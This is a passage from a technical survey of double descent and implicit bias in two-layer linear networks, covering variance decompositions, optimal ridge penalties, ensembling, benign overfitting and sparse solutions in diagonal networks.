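V_sl and V_li follow the same pattern, and V_sli is the remainder after subtracting the other six from the total variance.

An interaction can be large even when the main effects are zero. Suppose a prediction is the product of two independent fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. If we fix one toss and average over the other, the mean prediction is zero, so neither toss has a main effect. The prediction still has variance 1, and all of it comes from the interaction.

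In the proportional limit, V_l and V_li vanish. For Gaussian inputs, this follows from symmetry. The noise enters the fitted coefficients multiplied by the training inputs, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the noise's contribution, which therefore averages to zero over the inputs for any W. Label noise affects the variance only through its interaction with the sampled inputs.

The other five components are generally nonzero. Lin and Dobriban prove that when h = n < d, V_si and V_sli go to infinity as the penalty goes to zero, while V_s, V_i, V_sl and the bias stay finite. V_si does not involve label noise, so the peak appears even with noiseless labels. Label noise adds to the peak through V_sli.

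Their formulas give the following values for h/d = 0.8, d/n = 1.25, r² = 1 and σ = 0.3, where h = n. The right-hand column uses the penalty that minimises the risk.

| Component | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.3625 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.076 | 0.311 |
| V_s (inputs) | 0.145 | 0.101 |
| V_i (first layer) | 0.131 | 0.049 |
| V_sl (inputs and noise) | 0.171 | 0.029 |
| V_si (inputs and first layer) | 0.792 | 0.058 |
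| V_sli (all three) | 0.236 | 0.010 |
| Risk | 1.550 | 0.558 |

With the small penalty, V_si accounts for about half the risk. Reducing λ to 0.0001 raises the risk to 14.6, and the two diverging terms make up nearly all of it.

Each competing definition of bias adds up a different set of these components. At λ = 0.01, the strict bias is 0.08. The fixed-design bias adds V_s, V_i and V_si to it, for a total of 1.14, while Rocks and Mehta's bias adds only V_i, for a total of 0.21.

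Adlam and Pennington reached a similar result for a Gaussian first layer followed by an activation function. They prove that only one way of dividing the variance treats all the sources symmetrically and gives consistent totals for every subset of them. In their model, too, the terms for noise alone and for noise with initialisation vanish, and the two terms that diverge at the threshold are those that combine inputs with initialisation, with and without noise. Because the two groups used different mathematical tools and different distributions for W, the finding is unlikely to depend on the choice of an orthogonal layer.

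The ranking of the components is less general. When Lin and Dobriban simulated inputs with correlated neighbouring coordinates, V_si was still the largest variance component at a correlation of 0.5, but V_sl and V_sli were larger at 0.9. Atanasov and colleagues later derived a similar decomposition for inputs with unequal variances, and found a regime in which the variance due to the random features limits performance even though the network has more features than samples.

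### How the order of averaging shifts the blame

Before these symmetric decompositions, researchers averaged over one source of randomness at a time and recorded how much variance each step removed. This method assigns the first source all the variance from its interactions with the others.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, used the order noise, first layer, inputs for a random first layer with an activation function. They concluded that the peak comes entirely from label noise and initialisation, because the part they assigned to the inputs stayed finite. Lin and Dobriban showed that another order leads to a different conclusion. For the example above at λ = 0.01, the total variance of 1.47 divides as follows.

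| Order of averaging | Label noise | Inputs | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, first layer, inputs | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Noise, inputs, first layer | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Inputs, noise, first layer | 0 | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| First layer, inputs, noise | 0 | 0.32 | 1.16 |

The large entry moves between columns because V_si depends on both the inputs and the first layer. Every row is calculated correctly, but the "variance due to initialisation" is 0.13 in one row and 1.16 in another.

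Adlam and Pennington make the same criticism of earlier work by Neal and colleagues, who divided the variance of trained networks into a part due to sampling and a part due to optimisation. Neal and colleagues averaged over initialisations first and attributed all the variance this removed to optimisation, so the optimisation part includes both diverging terms. If they had averaged over the data first, both terms would have been attributed to sampling.

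### Why the interaction is so large

Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why the interaction terms are so large. For the Gaussian network without a penalty, the reason may be that the stray coefficients in directions the training inputs leave unconstrained are very large just above h = n.

For a fixed dataset, redrawing W changes the stray coefficients, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. They average to zero over W, so they contribute nothing to V_s or V_sl. For a fixed W, redrawing the inputs changes both the unconstrained directions and the vector a, and most of the error again cancels when averaged over the inputs. As with the two coin tosses, the error is large for almost every pair of dataset and first layer, but small after averaging over either one.

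A nearly singular first layer does not by itself make the risk peak. When h = d < n, W is square and has some tiny singular values, but the risk has no peak. Rocks and Mehta explain that W transforms training and test inputs in the same way, so a direction that W nearly erases is equally weak in both. In contrast, when h = n < d, the product of the training inputs and W has weak directions along which new inputs are not weak.

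### The best penalty removes the peak

For any fixed sizes, Lin and Dobriban find a single penalty that minimises the risk:

λ* = (d/n)(1 − h/d + σ²/r²).

This is the usual formula for ridge regression with the lost signal counted as noise. When the true coefficients are random, the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the product of n and the average squared coefficient. Here the noise variance is σ² + r²(1 − h/d) and the average squared coefficient is r²/d, so λ* = [σ² + r²(1 − h/d)] / (n r²/d). The best penalty is larger for a narrower network because more of the signal is lost and counts as noise.

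At this penalty the risk is

r² × {(d/n)(1 − σ²/r²) − 1 + √([(d/n)(1 + σ²/r²) + 1]² − 4h/n)} / (2d/n).

The width appears only in the term −4h/n under the square root, so the risk never rises with width. The following results are for different widths, with d/n = 1.25 and σ = 0.3 held fixed.

| h/d | h/n | Risk at λ = 0.01 | λ* | Risk at λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
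| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.71 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

At the fixed small penalty, the risk is highest slightly below h = n, because the lost signal is still shrinking as the network widens. At the best penalty there is no peak. The improvement comes from V_si and V_sli, which at h/d = 0.8 fall from 0.79 to 0.06 and from 0.24 to 0.01, while the bias rises from 0.08 to 0.31.

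Lin and Dobriban also prove that, for Gaussian inputs and randomly drawn true coefficients, no other way of training the second layer from the hidden values Wx alone does better in the limit. A method that uses the raw inputs could do better. The last row of the table, where the orthogonal layer loses no information, gives the result for ridge regression on the raw inputs.

With the penalty reset to λ* at every size, the components change as follows.

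| Quantity at λ* | As width grows | As the number of samples grows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | falls | falls |
| Bias | falls | falls |
| Total variance | rises, or rises then falls | rises then falls if h > d/2, otherwise rises |
| V_sl + V_sli | rises | rises then falls |
| V_i | rises then falls | rises |

The total variance can peak even when the risk does not. Lin and Dobriban found that if R is the risk at λ* as a fraction of r², the bias is r²R² and the variance is r²R(1 − R). The variance is therefore largest when the risk is half that of predicting zero. In the example this happens at h/d ≈ 0.87, where the risk is 0.5 and still falling.

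The relation, which they call surprising, follows from the fit being optimal. By symmetry, the average fitted vector is cβ* for some c between 0 and 1. Multiplying an optimal fit by a constant cannot improve it, so its average squared length equals its average inner product with β*, which is cr². The variance is then cr² − c²r² = r²c(1 − c), and the risk is r²(1 − c). A projection has the same property, which is why Yang and colleagues' formulas for unlimited data fit the same pattern with c = h/d. As a model improves from predicting nothing to predicting perfectly, c goes from 0 to 1, so the variance must rise and then fall. Unlike the spike at h = n, which a suitable penalty removes, this kind of hump does not indicate overfitting.

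### What ensembling removes

Ensembling means training K networks with independent first layers on the same data and averaging their predictions. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) points out that every member has the same expected predictor over draws of W. Averaging can therefore reduce only the variance that involves W. In Lin and Dobriban's notation, averaging divides V_i, V_si and V_sli by K and leaves the bias, V_s and V_sl unchanged.

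At h = n and λ = 0.01, the components that involve W add up to 1.16 and the rest to 0.39, so an ensemble of K networks has a risk of 0.39 + 1.16/K. An ensemble of two has a risk of 0.97, and an ensemble of seven does about as well as a single network with the best penalty.

Averaging networks trained on independent datasets would also remove the peak. Adlam and Pennington call this bagging and show that it also shrinks both diverging terms. Averaging over every combination of k_P first layers and k_D datasets divides those terms by k_P × k_D. For a fixed number of networks, the best ratio of datasets to first layers is (V_s + V_l + V_sl)/V_i, or about 2.4 in the example. In their model, ensembling is usually more efficient at small widths and bagging at large widths. But this comparison assumes that fresh datasets are available, and anyone who had them could instead pool them into one larger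 training set.

An infinite ensemble has a simple description in the linear model. Adding the bias, V_s and V_sl in Lin and Dobriban's formulas gives exactly the risk of one-layer ridge regression on the raw inputs, with λ replaced by

λ̃ = λ + ½(d/h − 1)[λ + 1 − h/n + √((λ + h/n − 1)² + 4λ)].

Averaging over first layers therefore recovers the input directions that each network loses, but it also increases the effective penalty. For h below n, this extra penalty remains even when λ = 0, and it grows without limit as the networks become narrower. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the same effect in their model, where it makes ensembles of narrow networks perform worse.

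In the example, λ = 0.01 corresponds to λ̃ = 0.036. The best penalty on the raw inputs is 0.1125, which the ensemble reaches when each network uses λ = 0.05. The ensemble's risk is then 0.36, while each member alone has a risk of 0.80. The best penalty for a single network is about seven times larger, so networks should be regularised less in an ensemble than alone. D'Ascoli and colleagues also found this, and in their calculations an infinite ensemble with a tiny penalty always beat one network with the best penalty. That result does not fully hold in the linear example, where the ensemble's risk rises to 0.56 as λ goes to zero at h = n, no better than one network with the best penalty.

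A single wider network can also match the risk of an ensemble with fewer hidden units. Above the threshold with no penalty, the members of a Gaussian ensemble agree on the coefficients in the span of the training inputs and differ only in their stray coefficients. Averaging K members divides the squared length of the stray coefficients by K, so K networks of width h have the same risk as one network of width n + K(h − n). For example, ten networks of width 1.1n match a single network of width 2n, but use 11n hidden units in total. In general, the ensemble needs (K − 1)n more hidden units than the single network to reach the same risk.

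d'Ascoli and colleagues identify two situations that favour the ensemble. Doubling the width of a network with n/2 hidden units puts it right at the peak, while averaging two such networks does not. Training the second layer exactly also requires inverting an h × h matrix, so two small networks cost less than one of twice the width.

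## Risk when the first layer is trained

The peak at h = n appears when the first layer is random and frozen. Ba and colleagues also solved the reverse case, in which the second layer a is fixed at a nonzero value and gradient flow trains the first layer W from zero. They state in Proposition 3 that W has rank one throughout training and that the network converges to the least-squares solution on the raw inputs, or to the minimum-norm least-squares solution if there is more than one. This happens at every width.

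The proof is short. With a fixed, W follows dW/dt = agᵀ, where g = Xᵀ(y − Xβ) as before. Every change to W is therefore the same column a times some row, and W = avᵀ for a vector v that accumulates the gradients. All the hidden units compute the same quantity vᵀx, up to a constant factor. The coefficients are β = Wᵀa = ‖a‖²v, so

dβ/dt = ‖a‖²g.

Training the first layer with the second-layer weights a held fixed is equivalent to one-layer regression at a different speed, so from a zero start it converges to the minimum-norm solution. Width can change the speed, through ‖a‖², but not the solution.

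The risk then equals that of the one-layer baseline. The two ways of training compare as follows for the earlier example with d/n = 2, r² = 1 and σ² = 1/16.

| h/n | Risk, first layer frozen | Risk, first layer trained from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 6.06 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 6.19 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| infinite | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Training the first layer lets each hidden unit point in any direction in the input space, so even a single unit can fit the data when d > n. The peak at h = n seen with a frozen first layer therefore disappears.

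The baseline's peak at n = d remains at every width, because training W does not remove the effect of the data matrix's small singular values. So this network shows double descent as the sample size grows but not as the width grows. Ba and colleagues conclude that the models in which double descent had been proved may not represent trained two-layer networks. They also found the same independence of width in some networks with an activation function.

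If W starts from random entries of variance τ² instead of zero, the equation for β still holds exactly, but β starts at W(0)ᵀa. As in one-layer regression, training does not change the part of this starting value outside the span of the inputs. For isotropic inputs, that part adds τ²‖a‖²(d − n) to the risk on average. Width then affects the final risk only if ‖a‖² or τ² depends on it.

### Training both layers from balanced weights

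When both layers learn, the equation becomes dβ/dt = (‖a‖²I + WᵀW)g, and in general the right-hand side is not a function of β alone. Balanced weights, for which aaᵀ = WWᵀ, are an exception. Both matrices change at the rate Wgaᵀ + agᵀWᵀ, so gradient flow preserves their difference, and weights that start balanced stay balanced.

Balance is a strong condition. Since aaᵀ has rank one, W must have rank one too, and it takes the form W = auᵀ for some unit vector u. Then β = ‖a‖²u, so ‖β‖ = ‖a‖² and u = β/‖β‖. Substituting these gives

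dβ/dt = ‖β‖(I + uuᵀ)g.

The width has dropped out again. Two balanced networks of different widths that start from the same β follow exactly the same path.

The factor ‖β‖ makes training slow near the origin. The matrix I + uuᵀ doubles the part of the gradient that lies along β, because the network can lengthen β by increasing either layer but can turn it only by changing W. Because of this doubling, β can move in directions outside the span of the inputs. If β starts with a component outside the span, u has one too, so lengthening β also lengthens that component.

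Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, worked out where the path ends. The usual method is to find a function Q of β whose matrix of second derivatives, multiplied by dβ/dt, gives g. The gradient of Q then moves only within the span of the inputs. If that gradient is zero at the start, the final β is the exact fit with the smallest Q. No such Q exists for a fully connected linear network, so they allowed an extra positive factor in front of g. This factor changes how fast β moves along its path but not the path itself, so they describe it as warping time.

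For balanced weights, the result is simple enough to check by hand. Differentiating β/√‖β‖ halves the part of the motion that lies along β, which cancels the doubling, and leaves

d/dt (β/√‖β‖) = √‖β‖ g.

So the vector β/√‖β‖ moves only within the span of the training inputs, although β itself does not. It follows that, if training reaches zero loss, the final β minimises

‖β‖^(3/2) − (3/2) β(0)ᵀβ/√‖β(0)‖

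among all coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly. The first term has gradient (3/2)β/√‖β‖ and the second has gradient −(3/2)β(0)/√‖β(0)‖. At a minimum subject to Xβ = y, their sum must lie in the span of the inputs, and the equation of motion guarantees that it does.

Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2022), in *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, quote the result without the factor 3/2 in the linear term and build their analysis on that version. The factor is needed. If a network already fits every label, its gradient is zero, so training should leave it unchanged. With the factor, the expression correctly has its minimum at β(0). Without it, the minimum moves to (4/9)β(0), and the formula wrongly predicts that training shrinks any part of β(0) outside the span. The omission changes constants in their bounds but not the rates.

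### How the starting weights affect the risk

The final β consists of the minimum-norm solution plus a stray part outside the span of the inputs. Because β/√‖β‖ never changes outside the span, the stray part grows during training by the factor

√(‖β(∞)‖/‖β(0)‖),

where β(∞) is the final vector. In one-layer regression, or with a fixed second layer, this factor is 1.

For the example with d/n = 2, the minimum-norm solution has length 0.75. Solving for the final length gives the following risks.

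| Starting coefficients β(0) | Only first layer trained | Both layers trained, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| close to zero | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| random direction, length 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| random direction, length 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| random direction, length 1 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 β* | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| −0.1 β* | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Training magnifies the stray part of an initialisation of length 0.1 by a factor of 2.8. This is harmful if the initialisation points in a random direction, and worse if it points away from the true coefficients. But an initialisation that points towards them cuts the risk from 0.56 to 0.32, even at a tenth of the right length.

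As the start shrinks to zero, the stray part does too, and the network approaches the minimum-norm solution. The approach is slow because the length of the stray part falls only as the square root of the starting length. Azulay and colleagues prove the same limit for unbalanced starts that shrink to zero. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves it for fully connected linear networks with more than two layers.

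Adding a second fully trained layer, started near zero, leaves the implicit bias the same as in ordinary regression. This is not true of every two-layer network, since those with diagonal weight matrices are biased towards sparse solutions when they start near zero.

### Starting weights that are not balanced

Ordinary random weights are not balanced, since a random W has full rank. Azulay and colleagues could handle an unbalanced initialisation of any size only for a network with a single hidden unit whose second-layer weight is at least as large as its first-layer weight vector. With several units, each would need its own time warp.

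A single unit is still enough to show what imbalance does. Let its second-layer weight be a, its first-layer weight vector w, and δ = a² − ‖w‖², which training preserves. The part of w outside the span never changes, so the stray part of β = aw grows exactly as a does, where

a² = δ/2 + √(‖β‖² + δ²/4).

If δ is large, the second-layer weight a hardly moves, and the network behaves as if its second layer were fixed. In the example, the stray part grows by a factor of only 1.2 from a random start with a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.1, compared with 2.8 from a balanced start with the same β(0). The ratio between the layers therefore affects the solution even when β(0) is the same.

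Azulay and colleagues also consider the limit of very large starting weights, with the ratio between the layers held fixed. The weights then change so little, relative to their size, that the network trains like a model that is linear in its weights. It converges to the exact fit nearest to β(0), under a distance in which deviations along β(0) count less than others. For balanced weights, a squared deviation along β(0) counts half as much as one perpendicular to it.

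Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, asked which starting weights lead to the minimum-norm solution exactly. As in the analysis of the frozen layer, split W into W₀, which acts on the directions spanned by the training inputs, and W₁, which acts on the others. Training changes a and W₀ but never W₁, so the stray coefficients W₁ᵀa can change only through a. Min and colleagues show that they remain zero if, at the start,

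W₁ᵀa = 0 and W₁ᵀW₀ = 0.

The first condition is that β starts with no stray part, which would be enough in one-layer regression. Two layers also need the second condition, because training moves a along the columns of W₀, and if these overlap with the columns of W₁, the movement creates new stray coefficients. If both products start at zero, neither can make the other grow. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies both conditions, but the origin is a saddle point and training never leaves it.

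*On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, by Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, studies an initialisation that meets both conditions without knowledge of the data. The second layer starts at zero, and the d columns of W start perpendicular to one another, each with squared length 2γ, which requires h ≥ d. The paper proves that the network then converges to the minimum-norm solution for every γ > 0, so the initial scale does not affect the function it learns.

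The scale does affect the hidden layer. After training, W has one singular value of √(γ + √(‖β‖² + γ²)), and the other d − 1 are √(2γ). In the example with γ = 0.01, these values are 0.87 and 0.14, so the hidden layer is close to rank one. With γ = 10, all the singular values are about 4.47. The two networks compute the same function and so have the same risk, even though the first has learned a hidden feature and the second has kept nearly all its initial structure.

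Random weights approximately satisfy the two conditions if the network is wide enough, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. When every weight starts with variance 1/h, Min and colleagues show that the learned solution's distance from the minimum-norm solution is at most of order 1/√h. Their proof also needs training to converge quickly, before small overlaps can grow, and imbalance helps it do so. With one hidden unit and the single training example x = 1, the loss falls at the relative rate 2√(δ² + 4β²), so any nonzero imbalance δ keeps the rate above zero even if β passes through zero on the way to its target.

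A balanced network lacks this protection. If the label is 1 and training starts from a = −w, β stays negative and slowly rises to zero, where training stops at a saddle point. Azulay and colleagues therefore have to assume that training reaches zero loss. In the case that matters most here, d > n and β(0) has a component outside the span of the training inputs. The assumption then always holds if the weights are balanced and the training inputs are linearly independent. The component of β/√‖β‖ outside the span does not change during training, and ‖β‖ can never fall below the squared length of that component, so training cannot stall at the origin.

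The bound of Min and colleagues is too loose to be useful at realistic widths. For one output, it is at least 2e√(nd/h), where e ≈ 2.718, so it does not fall below 1 until h is about thirty times nd. With 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, that means about 59 million hidden units. The true coefficient vector has length 1 in the running example, so a bound above 1 is not very informative, and in the proportional limit the bound grows to infinity. The result describes extremely wide networks but does not settle what happens when h is comparable to n and d.

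### Benign overfitting

All the networks above fit noisy labels exactly when d > n. With isotropic inputs, this always harms prediction, as the one-layer baseline shows. Overfitting is called benign when a model that fits noisy training labels exactly still predicts nearly as well as possible on new data. Chatterji and colleagues study when this happens in a two-layer linear network trained from balanced weights.

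They allow inputs whose variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_d differ between directions. The idea is that a few strong directions carry most of what one needs to predict, while a great many weak ones absorb the noise. To make this precise, let S_k be the sum of all the variances after the first k, and define two effective ranks:

ρ_k = S_k/v_{k+1},

R_k = S_k²/(v²_{k+1} + … + v²_d).

Both quantities measure the effective number of weak directions. They equal d − k when the remaining variances are all equal, and are close to 1 when one of those variances is much larger than the rest, however many tiny variances follow. The theorem takes k to be the smallest number for which ρ_k is at least a large constant times n, so that the weak directions far outnumber the samples.

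The starting weights enter through a vector ψ, which predicts how large the stray part would be if nothing confined it to directions outside the span. From the exact solution, the stray part is β(0)/√‖β(0)‖, projected outside the span and multiplied by √‖β(∞)‖. With many weak directions, most of the length of the final vector comes from fitted noise, and ‖β(∞)‖ is close to σ√(n/S_k). With the factor 3/2 restored, this gives

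ψ = (σ²n/S_k)^(1/4) β(0)/√‖β(0)‖.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the risk is at most a constant times the sum of three terms. Leaving out factors that depend on the noise level and the desired probability, these are:

- a bias term, ‖β* − ψ‖² S_k/n;
- a variance term, k/n + n/R_k;
- an error term, v₁‖ψ‖² [n/R_k + n²/ρ_k² + S_k/n + 1/n + k²/n²] × max(√(ρ₀/n), ρ₀/n, 1/√n).

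The proof requires d to be well above n + k, n to be well above both k and S_k, and the inputs and noise to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The variance term has two parts. Estimating k strong coefficients from n samples contributes about k/n, as in classical regression. The remaining noise spreads over roughly R_k weak directions, where it does little harm to predictions, and contributes n/R_k. The bias term contains ‖β* − ψ‖², whereas for the minimum-norm solution it would contain ‖β*‖², so the initialisation acts as a prior guess at β*.

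The starting weights do not appear in the variance term. Label noise changes the coefficients within the span of the inputs, where every exact fit agrees, and the starting weights matter only outside it. This separation is not perfect, because the multiplier √‖β(∞)‖ depends on the noise, so noisier labels also produce a larger stray part. Chatterji and colleagues account for these fluctuations in the error term. Strictly, then, the starting weights do affect the variance over label noise, though only slightly in the setting of the theorem.

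### A worked example with strong and weak directions

Their simplest example has k directions of variance 1, and the rest have a small variance ε. Take n = 1,000, d = 100,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.001. The weak directions have a total variance of S_k ≈ 100, and both effective ranks are about 100,000, a hundred times the number of samples. For this model the theorem has a sharper bias term, which treats the two groups of directions separately. The terms below omit all constants and logarithmic factors, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

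| Term | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, strong directions | (εd/n)² × squared length of β* − ψ there | 0.01 × squared length |
| Bias, weak directions | ε × squared length of β* − ψ there | 0.001 × squared length |
| Variance | k/n + n/d | 0.02 |
| Error term | [n/d + εd/n + 1/n + k²/n²] × √((k + εd)/n) × ‖ψ‖² | 0.037 ‖ψ‖² |

Suppose that β* has length 1 and lies entirely in the strong directions, the noise variance is 1, and training starts close to zero. The terms then add up to 0.03, while predicting zero gives a risk of 1. Bach's formulas for the minimum-norm solution, which include the constants omitted here, give 0.027. With isotropic inputs and the same n, d, signal, noise and training method, the minimum-norm solution has a risk of 1.00, no better than predicting zero.

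In Bach's terms, the weak directions create an effective penalty S_k/n of about 0.1. This is well below the variance of the strong directions and well above that of the weak ones, so the network learns the strong coefficients almost fully and the rest hardly at all.

In the same example, the upper bound is larger for a perfect initial guess, ψ = β*, than for a start near zero. The perfect guess eliminates the bias term but raises the error term to 0.037, whereas a start near zero gives a bias term of 0.01 and an error term of zero. This is a weakness of the bound, because the multiplier in the exact solution differs from its predicted value by only a few per cent, so a perfect guess would remove nearly all the bias.

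Chatterji and colleagues give a formula for the length of such a start, β(0), based on a guess at β*. In this example, the formula gives 0.71 β* for a perfect guess, but it is missing a factor, and the correct start is 0.32 β*. Starting at 0.71 β* makes ψ equal to 1.5 β*, which overshoots β* and leaves about a quarter of the bias.

### Random starts and the limits of implicit regularisation

A good initial guess lowers the risk, but networks usually start from random weights, which contain no information about the answer. Chatterji and colleagues prove that if the starting weights are independent of the data and β(0) has the same distribution as −β(0), the expected risk is at least that of the minimum-norm solution.

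This is because reversing the sign of β(0) reverses the stray part and changes nothing else. One sign may bring the network closer to β*, but the other takes it further away, and the average risk over the two signs is higher than with no stray part. In the earlier table, starting from 0.1 β* gives a risk of 0.32 and starting from −0.1 β* gives 0.88. The average is 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the minimum-norm solution.

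Chatterji and colleagues state the result for the balanced solution, which excludes most random initial weights used in practice, but the argument also works for Gaussian weights. Suppose the entries of W start as independent Gaussian draws with mean zero, independent of a, and training ends in an exact fit. Training never changes W₁, and W₁ does not affect how a and W₀ develop. Reversing the sign of W₁ at the start therefore reverses the final stray coefficients W₁ᵀa and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. So at any width, and whether or not the layers are balanced, training from such a start gives no lower risk on average than the minimum-norm solution.

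Implicit regularisation does not always produce double descent in two-layer linear networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a common belief that double descent is a consequence of implicit bias, because gradient methods pick out the simpler of the many networks that fit the data. In the fully connected linear network with one output, gradient flow does favour a simple solution, but it is the minimum-norm solution, which one-layer regression already finds. Adding a second layer with random starting weights can only match that solution or fall short of it. When training starts from W = 0 and a is held fixed, the risk is the same at every width, so the preference for simple solutions produces no second descent in width.

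A small norm does not guarantee good predictions either. In the two cases with n = 1,000 and d = 100,000, the preference for a small norm gives a risk of 0.027 when the inputs have a few strong directions that carry the signal, and 1.00 when they do not. A network can beat the minimum-norm solution without contradicting the lower bound if its starting weights contain information, for example from earlier training on a related task. The advantage then comes from the earlier data.

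## Two-layer diagonal networks and sparse solutions

A fully connected network with one output ends at the minimum-norm solution if training starts near zero, just as one-layer regression does. A two-layer diagonal network removes most of the connections. It has h = d, and hidden unit i receives only input i, so W is diagonal with entries w₁, …, w_d. Each coefficient is the product of its own pair of weights, βᵢ = aᵢwᵢ. The network can still represent every linear function, but from small starting weights gradient flow instead favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero or nearly zero.

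### Why large coefficients grow faster

The training equation for each coefficient is

dβᵢ/dt = (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)gᵢ.

Each coefficient responds only to its own entry of g, at a speed that depends on its own weights. Substituting aᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ and wᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ gives the signed form

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) train u and v directly, starting every entry of both at α. The coefficients then start at exactly zero while the weights are nonzero, so training doesn't begin at a saddle point.

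Gradient flow gives duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2vᵢgᵢ. One weight grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product stays at α². It follows that uᵢ² + vᵢ² = √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴), and

dβᵢ/dt = 4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) gᵢ.

While a coefficient is much smaller than α², the square root is nearly constant and the coefficient grows at a steady rate, as in one-layer regression. Once it is much larger than α², it grows exponentially because its rate of growth is proportional to its size.

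Suppose two coefficients have constant gradients of 1 and 0.5. With α = 10, the second is at 0.5 when the first reaches 1. With α = 0.01, the second is only at 0.01, so a twofold difference in gradient produces a hundredfold difference in size. In real training the gradients shrink as the fit improves, so the coefficients that grew first can fit the labels before the others have grown.

The two cases illustrate what Woodworth and colleagues call the kernel and rich regimes. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to uᵢ and vᵢ are 2uᵢxᵢ and −2vᵢxᵢ, and they act as the features that training combines. In the kernel regime, the weights start so large that these features stay nearly fixed, as in the fully connected network with very large starting weights. In the rich regime, the features change substantially because the weights start so small that a weight has to grow many times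 over to produce a useful coefficient.

### The implicit regulariser

The training equation can be rewritten as

d/dt arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = 4gᵢ.

The vector with entries arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) starts at zero and moves only within the span of the training inputs. It is also the gradient of

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

So if training reaches zero loss, the final β is the exact fit with the smallest Q. This is the main theorem of Woodworth and colleagues, and it holds for every α. Deriving it requires no time warping, unlike deriving the 3/2-power regulariser of balanced, fully connected networks.

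When all the coefficients are much smaller than α², Q is close to Σβᵢ²/(4α²), and the network finds the minimum-norm solution. When the nonzero coefficients are much larger than α²,

Q ≈ ln(1/α²) Σ|βᵢ| + Σ|βᵢ|(ln|βᵢ| − 1).

As α shrinks, the first term dominates and the network approaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). But the logarithm grows slowly, from 9.2 at α = 0.01 to 27.6 at α = 0.000001.

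In one-layer regression, gradient flow picks the exact fit whose weights lie closest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this does not hold for two-layer diagonal networks. Penalising distance from the starting weights gives the same two limits as Q, but it approaches the ℓ1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, much faster than Q does.

The starting weights can differ between coordinates. In the kernel regime, the network penalises a coefficient less if its weights start larger. This preference disappears as all the starting weights shrink together. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, for a more general class of two-layer diagonal networks, infinitesimal starting weights lead to a solution that minimises a modified ℓ1 norm.

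### Two coefficients and one training example

With a single training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 2, every point on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits exactly. The shortest such vector is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both inputs. The one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which uses only the second input, because a unit of β₂ contributes twice as much to the prediction as a unit of β₁. Minimising Q gives the following solutions.

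| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| close to zero | 0 | 1 |

All these networks have zero training error, but which one predicts best depends on the true coefficients. The network trained from a small initialisation predicts well if only the second input matters, and badly if the true coefficients are (0.4, 0.8).

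### Sparse regression

Woodworth and colleagues tested the effect on a problem whose true solution is sparse. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, the label noise has variance 0.01, and the nonzero true coefficients are equal, and their squares sum to 1. In the main simulation, five of the 1,000 coefficients are nonzero and there are 100 samples. The error on new data fell as α decreased.

Their regulariser also allows an approximate calculation of the risk. In high dimensions, a penalty that is a sum over coordinates acts on each coefficient as though training had observed its true value plus Gaussian noise, and one can solve for the noise level that is consistent with the resulting risk. For very large α, this reproduces the one-layer formula. With 100 samples it gives:

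| Starting scale α | Approximate risk |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 |
| close to zero | 0.009 |

Nearly all of the improvement occurs between α = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Random starting weights produced no such improvement in the fully connected network.

When k of the d true coefficients are nonzero, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of k log d samples to predict well, whereas the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of d. For each sample size, Woodworth and colleagues recorded the largest α that kept the error on new data at or below 0.025. Near the smallest sample size at which the ℓ1 solution meets this target, α had to be extremely small, but slightly more data allowed a much larger α.

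### The peak at n = d remains

When n ≥ d, there is only one least-squares solution, so the starting scale can't affect the result of full training. We can use the same approximation to see how this affects the sparse problem as the dataset grows.

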